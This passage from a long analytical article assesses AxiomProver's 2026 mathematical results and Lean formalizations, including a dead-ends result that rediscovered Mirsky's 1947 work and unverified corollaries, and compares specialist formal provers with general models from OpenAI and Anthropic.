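| Fel's conjecture | Fel, 2020 | Fel | Open but little tried |
| Partially regular primes | Axiom's team, 2026 | Nobody else | A new question |
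| Dead ends | Axiom's team, 2026, from a related question of 2020 | Leon Mirsky | Solved in 1947 |

None of the four problems had the long history people usually expect of an open problem. For comparison, Axios reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had solved the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946.

### Two conjectures by other people

The k-differentials conjecture is the most likely of the four to have been unsolved in the strong sense. It was in print as Conjecture A.10, and Chen and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem on spheres and doughnuts depended on it. Mathematicians rarely leave a condition on a theorem if they can remove it, so this is good evidence that Chen and Gendron had tried to prove the conjecture. It then stayed open for about five years, though it isn't clear how many other people looked at it. Chen and Gendron are geometers and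 the missing step was number theory, so a specialist in Jacobi symbols might have found it fairly quickly. Dawei Chen eventually took the problem to Ono, a number theorist.

Fel's conjecture was just as open but had attracted much less attention. In the forum discussion that Nguyễn opened, Thomas Browning traced it to a paper with six citations, five from papers Fel wrote alone and one from Axiom. Timothy Chow added that it wasn't clear whether anyone except Fel had worked on it. Ono had written a paper with Fel on related conjectures, but nobody has reported that he tried this one.

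Axiom's description of the conjecture as "open and nontrivial" is fair. The headline on Harvey's article, which refers to a problem "No Human Could Crack", is unjustified because only one person is known to have tried.

Chow explained that the number of attempts matters because people learn that a problem is hard mainly by watching others fail at it. The length of the solution is a poor guide to difficulty, because a short proof can take decades to find and still look obvious afterwards. So he didn't accept that the short proof of Fel's conjecture meant it must have been easy, but without a record of failed attempts there was no good evidence that it was hard either.

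### Dead ends in square-free walks

A whole number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. So 51 = 3 × 17 is square-free, but 56 is not, because it is a multiple of 4. In *Walking to infinity along some number theory sequences*, Miller, Peng and colleagues (2020) asked whether one can start from a square-free number and append digits on the right for ever, with every number along the way square-free. From 5, for example, one can go to 51 and then to 519 = 3 × 173.

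A dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free whichever digit is appended to it. Miller and colleagues had found one, 231,546,210,170,694,222. In the dead-ends paper, Chen and colleagues asked how common such numbers are.

About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free (the exact proportion is 6/π²), so a random number fails to be square-free 39.2% of the time. If the ten extensions failed independently, all ten would fail with probability 0.392¹⁰, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. The starting number must also be square-free, and multiplying by 0.608 to account for this gives about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵. By this rough estimate, one whole number in 19,000 is a dead end.

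The true figure is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 760 million. The estimate is too high by a factor of about 40,000.

The extensions don't fail independently because they are ten consecutive numbers, from 10*N* to 10*N* + 9, and a given square can divide only a few of them. The number 4 divides two or three. The number 9 divides at most one, because it could divide two only if they were the first and the last, and then *N* would be a multiple of 9 and not square-free. The square of any larger prime also divides at most one. A third of all whole numbers are multiples of 4 or 9, so these two squares account for most of the 39.2%, but together they can rule out at most four of the ten extensions. The next square, 25, can rule out one more. For all ten to fail, each of the remaining extensions, of which there are at least five, would have to be divisible by a different prime square, 49 or larger.

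Miller and colleagues' example uses the smallest possible primes. The squares of 2, 3 and 5 rule out five of the digits, and the squares of 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 rule out one each. Such a coincidence is far rarer than ten independent failures.

Miller and colleagues had already conceded that their "toy model has several issues", including the independence assumption. The estimate's failure was therefore not very surprising, though the size of the failure may have been.

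### How the exact density comes out

The method is easiest to follow in base 2, where appending a digit to *N* gives only 2*N* or 2*N* + 1. The smallest dead end is 22, since 44 is a multiple of 4 and 45 is a multiple of 9.

If *N* is odd and square-free, 2*N* is square-free too, so a dead end has to be even. It then remains to count the even square-free numbers *N* for which 2*N* + 1 is not square-free. One does this by subtraction:

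- The even square-free numbers make up 2/π² of all whole numbers, or 20.26%.
- For 2*N* + 1 to be square-free as well, *N* has to avoid two remainders on division by 9, two on division by 25, and so on. The proportion of such *N* is ¼ × (1 − 2/9)(1 − 2/25)(1 − 2/49)…, or 16.13%.
- The difference is 4.13%, which agrees with the value that Chen and colleagues give for base 2. The independence estimate would be 9.3%.

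In base 10 the subtraction is longer. For each of the 1,024 possible sets of digits, Chen and colleagues work out how often *N* and all its extensions by those digits are square-free, then add or subtract each result depending on the size of the set. Many of the infinite products are related, so they reduce the calculation to 22 of them. The proof also has to show that very large primes *p* have little effect on the result, because only about one number in *p*² is a multiple of *p*².

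Axiom's staff asked AxiomProver to find a formula in every base and prove it. On the other three problems, the system received the statement it had to prove, so in one respect this was the most impressive of the four runs.

### Mirsky's priority

After Axiom posted the paper, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told the company that Leon Mirsky had obtained the result in 1947. Chen and colleagues added a prominent update below the abstract. They explain that they had "mistakenly assumed" that the 2024 published version of the paper by Miller and colleagues gave the current state of the question. That paper doesn't cite Mirsky, whose work "seems to have been forgotten". Chen and colleagues also say they won't submit their manuscript to a journal.

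This was a good way to handle the mistake, which was easy to make. Mirsky's paper is titled *Note on an asymptotic formula connected with r-free integers*. An *r*-free integer is not divisible by any *r*th power larger than 1, so square-free numbers are the case *r* = 2. Somebody searching for digits, walks or dead ends would have had little chance of finding the paper. Miller and Scott Kominers, who had both published on walks of this kind, commented on an early version of Axiom's paper, but the mistake remained.

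An older proof doesn't make the Lean proof any less correct, because Lean's kernel doesn't check for novelty. If Mathlib contained the whole mathematical literature, searching it could catch some repetitions, but the searcher would still have to recognize the same theorem in different notation. AxiomProver's instructions for this problem were to read one file containing the question, and didn't include checking whether anyone had already answered it.

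It is also harder to say how much AxiomProver discovered. The method is standard, and the underlying model's training data could have included Mirsky's paper or later work based on it. There is no evidence that the system copied anything, but one can't rule out that it copied the whole solution, as one could if the problem had been unsolved.

*On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Kominers and Miller, gives a kinder account. A footnote credits Axiom with having "refined and optimized" the results on square-free numbers before Axiom learned that this line of work had rederived Mirsky's results.

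### Whether a walk can go on for ever

Neither Mirsky nor AxiomProver answered Miller and colleagues' original question, whether an infinite square-free walk exists. Miller and colleagues conjectured that one does. Chen and colleagues report a probability of about 0.99991, under their random model, that one exists from a given starting number. Miller and colleagues also listed the first 17 terms of a walk beginning 2, 21, 210, 2101, in which each step appends the smallest digit that keeps the number square-free.

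The rarity of dead ends makes the conjecture more believable but doesn't prove it. A walk visits only one number of each length, and we can't infer from a density of one in 760 million whether those particular numbers are dead ends. A walk can also reach a number that isn't itself a dead end but from which every path eventually leads to one.

In February 2026 Chen and colleagues wrote that the conjecture "remains open", and nobody seems to have settled it since. Mosahab and colleagues, writing in October, report no proof for square-free numbers but prove results about walks along other sequences. For example, an infinite walk along the powers of 2 exists in base 10 if any number of digits may be appended at each step. They also show that no infinite walk along the Fibonacci numbers exists in any base when the number of digits appended at each step has a fixed limit.

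Someone who read that Axiom had solved an open problem about square-free walks could easily have thought it was the infinite walk problem, which somebody else had posed as a conjecture. AxiomProver instead proved a fact about the obstacles to such a walk.

### Regular primes and Bernoulli numbers

The fourth result concerns an old approach to Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer tried to prove it for a prime exponent *p* by factorizing *x*ᵖ + *y*ᵖ in a larger number system. But numbers in such a system may factorize into primes in more than one way. The class group is a finite object that measures how badly unique factorization fails. If *p* does not divide the size of the class group, Kummer's argument works, and *p* is called regular.

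One can test this with Bernoulli numbers, the sequence of fractions that also appears in the proof of Fel's conjecture. The ones with even index begin like this:

| Index | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli number | 1/6 | −1/30 | 1/42 | −1/30 | 5/66 | −691/2730 |

A prime *p* is regular if it divides none of the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers at even indices from 2 to *p* − 3. The prime 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator at index 12. Carl Ludwig Siegel conjectured that about 39% of primes are irregular, so a theorem about almost all primes must use a condition weaker than regularity.

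*Almost all primes are partially regular* weakens the condition by testing only the early indices, up to

√*p* / (log *p*)^α

where log is the natural logarithm and α is any fixed number greater than ½. For 691 this limit is never more than 10, whichever α one chooses, so the bad numerator at index 12 lies outside the range and 691 counts as partially regular. The theorem is that the share of primes up to *X* that fail the weaker test shrinks to zero as *X* grows.

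### Why few primes can fail

The proof is a counting argument. Multiplying the six numerators in the table, ignoring signs, gives 5 × 691 = 3,455. Any prime that fails the test up to index 12 must divide this product, so only 5 and 691 could fail. The prime 5 passes because the test stops at index 2 for a prime that small. So 691 is the only prime that fails up to index 12.

The general proof does the same with a limit that grows:

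1. Multiply the numerators of the Bernoulli numbers up to some limit *m*. Every prime that fails within that range divides the product.
2. A number with many different prime factors has to be large, since it is at least 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on. The numerators grow quickly, but not quickly enough for their product to have more than about *m*² different prime factors, give or take a constant.
3. Take *m* to be √*X* / (log *X*)^α. Then *m*² is *X* / (log *X*)^2α, and at most a constant times that many primes up to *X* can fail.
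4. There are about *X* / log *X* primes up to *X*. Since 2α is greater than 1, the failures become a smaller and smaller share of them.

This also explains the square root in the definition. If *m* were much larger than √*X*, the product could have more prime factors than there are primes up to *X*, and the argument would fail.

The Lean proof has about 3,500 lines. More than 1,000 of them prove a bound on the denominators of Bernoulli numbers, for which the readable version cites a classical theorem. In a separate experiment with extra resources, AxiomProver found that the constant in the final bound can be 10 for every α. Axiom's mathematicians had not asked for this result but added it to the paper as a remark. The *Almost all primes are partially regular* repository has the Lean files for both runs.

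### A question of Axiom's own

The subtitle of *Primes*, Axiom Math's post about the theorem, refers to a "350-year-old question". That can only be Fermat's, which Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor settled in the 1990s. The wording is more careful further down, where the post describes the theorem as "inspired by" a question with a long lineage, but it also calls the task given to AxiomProver an "open problem".

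In the paper, Axiom's team define partial regularity and ask, as their own question, whether it holds for almost all primes. They cite nobody who had asked this before. They also call the methods standard for experts in analytic number theory, so an expert who had thought of the question could probably have answered it. The theorem is new mainly because nobody is known to have thought of the question. Many research papers legitimately answer questions that their authors came up with, and a good question can be worth more than its answer, but "unsolved" suggests that somebody was waiting for a solution.

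The team describe the theorem and its main corollary as new "to the best of our knowledge". The dead-ends paper is a reason to take that phrase literally. Ken Ribet, who proved half of a theorem that the corollaries rely on, was one of three outside mathematicians who commented on an earlier version, which makes an overlooked precedent less likely. However, Miller and Kominers had read the dead-ends paper too.

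The theorem makes modest but real progress on the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture. The part of the class group that matters here splits into *p* − 1 pieces, half odd and half even. Bernoulli numbers determine whether the relevant odd pieces are trivial. Much less is known about the even ones, and the conjecture is that they are all trivial for every prime. Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection principle shows that if an even piece is non-trivial, so is a matching odd piece. Partial regularity means that the odd pieces in its range are trivial, so the matching even pieces are trivial too. For almost every prime, the conjecture therefore holds for an initial range of even pieces.

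For a prime near one million, with α = 1, that stretch covers only the even indices up to 72, which is 36 pieces out of about 500,000. The "almost every" claim is also weak unless *X* is very large. With α = 1 and the constant 10, the bound on the share of failures is roughly 10 / log *X*, which drops below 1% only when *X* has more than 400 digits. The true share of failures is probably far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

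Lean checked the theorem about Bernoulli numbers and the remark about the constant, but not the corollaries, which include one about the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture and others about modular forms and algebraic K-theory. The corollaries follow from deep theorems that the paper cites, and the team say they didn't ask AxiomProver to prove those theorems again. The deductions are short and easy for experts to check. Still, the corollaries are the main reason a number theorist would care about the result, so here too Lean did not check the most interesting part.

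### Whether the results matter

Mathematicians on the Lean forum disagreed about the importance of Fel's conjecture. Browning thought the announcement was "slightly overhyped". He found it interesting that AI was starting to tackle published conjectures, but thought it was a stretch to call this one a big deal.

Kevin Buzzard made the best case on the other side. Whatever one thinks of such problems in retrospect, he wrote, "humanity didn't seem to know the answer before, but now it does." He challenged anyone who thought the conjecture easy to prove it without looking at the published proof. His argument works for Fel's conjecture and the k-differentials, but not for the problem about dead ends, because the answer had been found 79 years earlier and forgotten.

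Buzzard and Browning are answering different questions. A machine that proves a previously unproved conjecture has shown ability, even if few people cared about the conjecture. The theorem's importance to mathematics depends on what other people do with it. I think both are right, and that the February results are much better evidence of ability than of importance.

Chow distinguished problems that need great ingenuity with simple tools from those that need command of a large body of earlier work. He compared the first kind of strength to MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with whatever is at hand, and the second to the Borg, the Star Trek aliens who absorb everything they meet. From Axiom's description of Fel's conjecture, he thought the company was claiming the second kind. The theorem on primes fits that kind well, since it combines several textbook facts. The k-differentials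 proof looks more like improvisation, because the tools were old and the difficulty was in seeing that they applied.

Another participant, Bryan Wang, quoted an essay by Timothy Gowers on which mathematical results survive. Gowers argues that there is too much mathematics for anyone to remember it all, so the results that last are those that people can organize and explain concisely. Few people will carefully read even the solution of a famous problem if it doesn't fit into a larger framework. By this standard the k-differentials result does best of the four, because it fills a gap in a theory that geometers were already building. Fel's formula is part of Fel's own research programme, and whether it lasts depends on whether others take up that programme.

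### The journals

Referees are supposed to judge whether a result is new and worth publishing, which Lean's kernel can't check. At the end of May 2026, Axiom told Axios that five "leading journals" had accepted papers with proofs from its system. It had others under review and six more in preparation. Ono said that, to the company's knowledge, it was the first to bring readable papers paired with AI-generated Lean proofs into journals "in this explicit way".

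Axios names neither the journals nor the papers. traeai's *Annals of Acad. Rom. Sci*, a machine-written summary of a Chinese news report, says that one paper, *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, was accepted. The abbreviation in its title probably stands for the Annals of the Academy of Romanian Scientists, which few mathematicians would call a leading journal. The summary also credits AxiomProver with settling six conjectures by Cristina Ballantine and others. Such a summary is weak evidence, but Axiom Math's *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, the page for the paper's Lean files, does list six conjectures as inputs. If the attribution to Ballantine and others is right, other people had posed these problems.

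The published accounts don't identify the other four journals. Axiom's post on partially regular primes has a link marked "Journal" beside the links to the preprint and the code, which suggests that a journal has accepted the paper. Since Axiom withheld the dead-ends paper, at most three of the five can be February papers, and at least two must be later work.

Five acceptances within four months is a good record for a discipline in which refereeing often takes a year. The acceptances show that editors and referees found the results new and interesting enough to print. The strength of that evidence depends on the journals, because standards vary enormously, and Axiom could settle the question by listing them. Referees also miss earlier work, as when the paper by Miller and colleagues appeared in a refereed journal in 2024 without citing Mirsky.

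### What has appeared since

By the autumn Axiom was choosing problems that were more clearly open. Its list of selected publications includes proofs of a conjecture by Browning and Sawin on random polynomials (a different Browning from the one on the forum) and of one by Bachmann and van Ittersum on polynomials in three variables. The company also lists a result on shuffling cards arranged in a circle, and explains that earlier efforts had failed because the key ingredients of Hubert Lacoin's proof for an ordinary deck don't work in that case. This is the sort of evidence of difficulty that Chow found missing in February, though it comes from the company that solved the problem.

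While formalizing a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, part of the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion in the argument. The theorem itself had never been in doubt, because other proofs of it were sound. Axiom's mathematicians wrote a new proof based on work from 1976. Formal checking is well suited to finding such errors, but it does not reveal whether an earlier paper has been overlooked.

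The best evidence that an Axiom theorem matters dates from October 2026. The company proved that the Dedekind zeta functions, a family that includes Riemann's, have no zeros in a band of width 1/32 along the edge of the region where zeros could lie. According to Axiom, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used this the next day in a major step towards Artin's conjecture on primitive roots. He showed that every whole number except −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for a positive proportion of primes, meaning that its powers leave every non-zero remainder when divided by the prime. None of the February results is known to have been used like that so soon. But the list credits the October proof to Axiom's mathematicians, building on other people's recent work, and credits AxiomProver with formalizing and verifying it.

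## Whether a specialist in formal proof keeps an advantage over the large laboratories

General models from OpenAI and Anthropic could both find new arguments and write Lean by the time Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver divided the work on the October theorem. Hong had founded the company expecting such models to struggle at least with Lean.

### The case for a specialist

In her Turing Post interview, Hong points out that language models are trained to predict the next word and then to satisfy human judges, whereas a mathematician doesn't give an answer just because other people call it correct. If a model learns from Lean's kernel, its reward depends only on the proof.

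The benefit of formal checking should grow with the length of the proof. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of writing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If a checker tests every step and the model can retry the ones that fail, the model needs about 1,010 attempts in total. Real proofs don't divide so neatly, but this is roughly why a company might expect ordinary language models to fail at long arguments and a formal prover to succeed.

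A specialist can also concentrate on tools that a general laboratory has less reason to build. Xin and colleagues said that no system before AXLE had offered strict Lean checking as a fast cloud service. According to the podcast Latent Space, Hong suggested in mid-2026 that the large laboratories still relied on proofs in ordinary language and did not train their models to write Lean proofs directly. The podcast's own summary was that language models were "not (currently) very good at proving things with Lean". If that had remained true, each theorem Axiom proved would have added to its lead.

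### The case for general models

Lean is free and Axiom doesn't own its kernel, so any laboratory can let its model run Lean, read the error messages and try again. Writing Lean is also a kind of programming, which the laboratories have strong commercial reasons to teach their models. Finding the idea for a proof draws on the whole mathematical literature, nearly all of it in ordinary language. A general model with a large budget might therefore learn both skills without anyone setting out to build a prover.

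Two papers from May 2026 support this view. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) describes a system whose default model is Claude Opus 4.7, a general model from Anthropic. One agent plans the proof and another writes Lean for one statement at a time. A checking agent, which can't edit anything, answers yes-or-no questions about the others' work. The agents repeat this process until Lean accepts the theorem or the system reaches a limit. The specialist part is the arrangement of the agents, which is much cheaper to build than a model.

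*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a direct test of how much such arrangements add. The most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from the list associated with Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. A basic agent, which alternated between a language model's attempts and Lean's checks, also solved those nine, but it cost more on the hardest ones. The saving is useful, but a specialist whose advantage is price can lose it whenever general models get cheaper.

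The distinction between specialists in formal proof and the large laboratories is also not clear-cut. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, the early landmark in Lean proving, and Xin and colleagues list later Lean systems from DeepSeek and Mistral AI, both of which also make general models.

### A contest and a set of research problems

AxiomProver solved all six problems at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 42 out of 42 with proofs checked in Lean. A general-purpose OpenAI model had scored 35 the year before, working in ordinary language. The seven-point gap, worth one problem, is weak evidence of an advantage because the two systems took different exams. The contest also can't measure any difference between systems that both get full marks.

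Research problems are a harder test. In February 2026, the month of Axiom's four announcements, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from mathematicians who had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of the ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. The company first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but concluded from the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis that it was wrong.

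Problem 2 supports Axiom's case for formal proof. The model's developers believed a fluent but flawed proof until outside experts corrected them. Lean would have rejected the proof, but only if someone had first written the statement and its definitions in Lean.

In another respect, OpenAI's test was more demanding than Axiom's. Outsiders picked the problems from several specialized fields, and OpenAI published its attempts at all ten, including the bad one. Axiom chose its own problems, at least one of them because it suited Mathlib, and announced only successes. But OpenAI's test was not well controlled. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, had it exchange messages with ChatGPT to check and format proofs, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts. The model was also still in training, and OpenAI says it solved problems 9 and 10 first and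 at least three others as it improved.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

General models can write Lean, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) showed in September. It announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude produced the proof in 11 days, working "largely autonomously", and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original paper is 129 pages long, but it cites a great deal of earlier mathematics that also had to be in Lean. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem since 2024 and expected it to take years.

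Anthropic had help from specialists. Tianyi Peng, who ran the project, also leads a group at Columbia University that builds tools for AI formalization. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's first attempt failed, and the breakthrough came when it gave Claude Prove2Me, an open-source tool that helps agents decide what to do next in a long job. Claude also used Buzzard's work.

The model was general, but it relied on specialist people and a specialist tool, so the result fits neither view perfectly. Knowing how to organize agents around Lean made the difference between failure and success, as Axiom would expect. But Anthropic got that knowledge from one researcher and a free tool, and a company worth $1.6 billion needs an advantage that is harder to copy.

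### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom answered seven weeks later with a much larger project. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, which don't break down any further. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, 16 families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Proving that the list is complete took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

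Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started with a plan of 108 milestones and 139 source works, which the project's website still displays. The 24 days may not include the time it took to prepare this plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, many more than a company would need just to start the agents, and lists eight of them as mathematical contributors.

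Another team is working on the same theorem. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes FormaTheoria, a system built by six researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University. Between 22 January and 2 August 2026, it formalized four important theorems on the way to the classification. One was the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. That theorem alone took an earlier team of 15 people six years to formalize.

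| Project | Team | Time | Published pages covered | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four theorems towards the classification | Tsinghua-led | 192 days | 1,037 | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 11 days | 129, plus background | 13 million |
| Whole classification | Axiom | 24 days | About 15,000 | 43.1 million |

Axiom covered more than 100 times as many pages per day as the Tsinghua-led team, which said in September that the complete classification was still very far off. This is Axiom's most impressive achievement. But the Tsinghua-led team's system, FormaTheoria, is also a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show how a specialist does against a large laboratory. The team also started in January, with the models available then, and probably had much less money. The gap between Axiom and Anthropic is smaller, with Axiom writing about 1.8 million lines a day and Claude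 1.2 million. Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics each did, because the same result can take more lines if the proof is clumsy.

A reader has more to check in the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups than in that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement has to define every family on the list, and a definition that is too broad makes the theorem easier to prove. If one family's definition accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

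### The errors in the published proof

The agents found many mistakes in the literature. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 deviations from the published record as noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), another Chinese news report, a proof Walter published in 1986 relied on a closure claim, roughly that certain operations on groups in a given collection always produce groups in the same collection. The claim fails for PSL₂(49), a group of 58,800 elements built from 2-by-2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements.

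Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, to replace the faulty argument with a new result called "Preservation of simple tops". 虎嗅网 reports that AI proved the new theorem and presents this as the moment when AI became a partner in discovery. Axiom credits its mathematicians with the new proof and AxiomProver only with formalizing it. The company's account is more believable because it had an incentive to claim more for its system.

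Finding errors doesn't seem to be unique to Axiom, either. The Tsinghua-led team resolved a conflict between the definitions in two classic sources and corrected wrong signs and subscripts. Anyone who formalizes old papers line by line will find such problems. Axiom found a more serious error partly because it got further.

By November the company was working at this scale regularly. It released about 16 million lines of Lean code formalizing the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, each Lean declaration has a tag linking it to the original text, so people and AI systems can use the code as a library. The library could be a more lasting advantage than speed because it helps with later proofs. Since the release is public, it also helps Axiom's rivals.

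### The Riemann hypothesis, and what Axiom added

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. The nontrivial zeros lie in a strip, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the strip's centre line, where the real part is ½. Their positions control how evenly the primes are spread. Axiom and Anthropic both worked on the hypothesis in 2026.

- In August, an internal version of Claude proved that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line. The previous record was about 41.6%, and mathematicians had raised it by less than one percentage point in 37 years.
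- In early September, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri found a shorter and stronger proof. AxiomProver formalized it within hours, according to 凤凰网's *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026).
- In October, Axiom proved its theorem on Dedekind zeta functions, which rules out zeros with real part above 31/32. It also showed that certain polynomials, whose roots would all have to be real and never positive if the hypothesis held, have almost all their roots where they should be. It wrote that the full conjecture "remains out of reach".
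- On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis.

The proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. Formal proof had become essential, as Axiom predicted, because nobody could have refereed such a proof by reading it. But the most famous formal proof of the year came from a general model and one mathematician, not from Axiom.

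Nine days later, Axiom posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026). A number field is the system of numbers one gets by adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions, and it is totally real if all the roots of that polynomial are real. Adding √2 gives a totally real field because both roots of *x*² − 2 are real, but adding the cube root of 2 does not, because *x*³ − 2 has two complex roots. Each number field has its own zeta function, and Axiom proved that for totally real fields all the zeros in the strip lie on the centre line. The paper also covers a related class, the CM fields.

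Some of this was already known. Alpöge and Claude's method also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, and the zeta function of the field made with √2 is Riemann's function multiplied by one of those. The theorem is new for more complicated fields, such as the one made with a root of *x*³ − 4*x* − 1, whose zeta function doesn't factor that way.

The proof follows the same plan as the one it extends. It bounds a determinant from above and below. The main terms of the two bounds agree, which leaves a one-sided estimate for a sum over primes. Edmund Landau's work explains why one side is enough. A zero off the line at real part ¾, for example, would make the count of primes up to *x* swing repeatedly both above and below its expected value by roughly *x*^¾. If the swings in even one direction are always smaller than that, there is no such zero.

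To move the argument to other fields, Axiom had to carry out the comparison on different geometric objects and use its own October theorem in place of a weaker classical result. It also relied on three results from the literature, and Lean checked only the deduction from them. Alpöge and Claude's formal proof makes no such assumptions. Hexagon, which hosts Axiom's paper, labels it a mix of human-written and AI-generated text and lists human understanding as "some parts".

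Nine days is very fast for a result of this kind, and it shows that Axiom's people and system can absorb a new method almost immediately. But the result extended a rival's proof, and Axiom can keep working this way only if the large laboratories keep publishing their proofs.

The October theorem has a stronger claim to being an independent achievement. It applies to every number field, whereas the November theorem leaves out most of them. Outsiders have also started to use it. *Irreducibility Testing of Sparse Polynomials over Integers is NP-hard* (2026), a paper on how hard it is to tell whether a polynomial with few terms can be factorized, uses it to make a conditional result unconditional. The paper also provides the outside check that formal statements need, confirming that the statement in Axiom's Lean code covers an arbitrary number field and that the function in the code agrees with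 the usual zeta function where both are defined.

### 722 manuscripts and eleven selected publications

OpenAI's October release is hard to compare with anything else because of its size. An unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

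About 45% of the papers, or 325, came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. More than half the papers had no code, so even if errors were equally likely with or without it, three withdrawn papers would all lack code about one time in six. Since the three shared one error, they are also closer to a single case. Xena also warns that nobody had yet systematically tested the Lean code that was included.

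Axiom Math's list of selected publications has eleven entries from September to December 2026. The nine it describes all have proofs that AxiomProver formalized at least in part. Three of those proofs assume results from the literature, and Axiom says so in the list. Axiom therefore routinely formalizes its main results and usually tells readers what the Lean proofs assume, which OpenAI did not do in its release. This may matter more than 700 extra papers to someone who has to rely on a theorem.

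The same list gives less evidence that AxiomProver can discover new mathematics. Most of the nine entries credit Axiom's mathematicians with the proof and AxiomProver with the formalization. Only the entry on the Collatz conjecture credits the system with developing the new mathematics autonomously. This may partly reflect how Axiom assigns credit, since the mathematicians probably used AI to find their arguments, and one entry mentions weeks of collaboration between people and AI. Still, OpenAI was getting new results from single prompts while Axiom mostly described its prover as a formalizer.

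Solving open problems no longer requires a laboratory's private model. At the end of November, Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) reported that a project called LuminaBench had solved 15 open problems with OpenAI's public model. The project checked the proofs in Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit them. In February, four such results had been enough for a company announcement. In September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed results by OpenAI's previous model in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography and said that Google had also reported advances.

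### Whether language models can leap

In its November 2025 essay, Axiom's discovery team wrote that it expected general language models to speed up "normal science", Thomas Kuhn's term for steady work within an accepted theory, but not to find the next Galois theory. The team described the models as "trained to synthesize, not to leap", because they learn from existing text and tend to produce output that lies between the examples they have seen.

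Read narrowly, the prediction has not failed. None of the 2026 results described here is a new theory on the scale of Galois's, which changed how mathematicians thought about equations. The Riemann hypothesis was an existing question that needed a proof.

However, the essay was badly wrong about what general models would be able to do. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. A reader who took the essay seriously would probably have guessed an even later date.

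The proof adapts an older argument about a simpler kind of zeta function, and it uses theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge had guided the search to a setting where these two ideas might work together. Claude's crucial suggestion was to chain many lifts, about √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*. One can still call this interpolation, but people prove most hard theorems by combining known ideas in unexpected ways. If that counts as interpolation, then models that interpolate can do nearly everything Axiom hoped its own system would do.

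The essay's alternative was to train small models on particular kinds of mathematical object, as Charton had done at Meta. The autumn results that Axiom advertised came from mathematicians and a prover. Axiom's descriptions of those results don't mention such small models, though they may have helped.

### Which models AxiomProver runs on

If AxiomProver were built on Claude or GPT, the general models would deserve at least some of the credit for its successes. Axiom adapts existing models. According to ZenML, it prefers open-source ones and finishes their training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Schneidman and colleagues confirm that Axiom trains models and runs its own "internal mathematical reasoning engine", which fits ZenML's description, but neither source names the base models.

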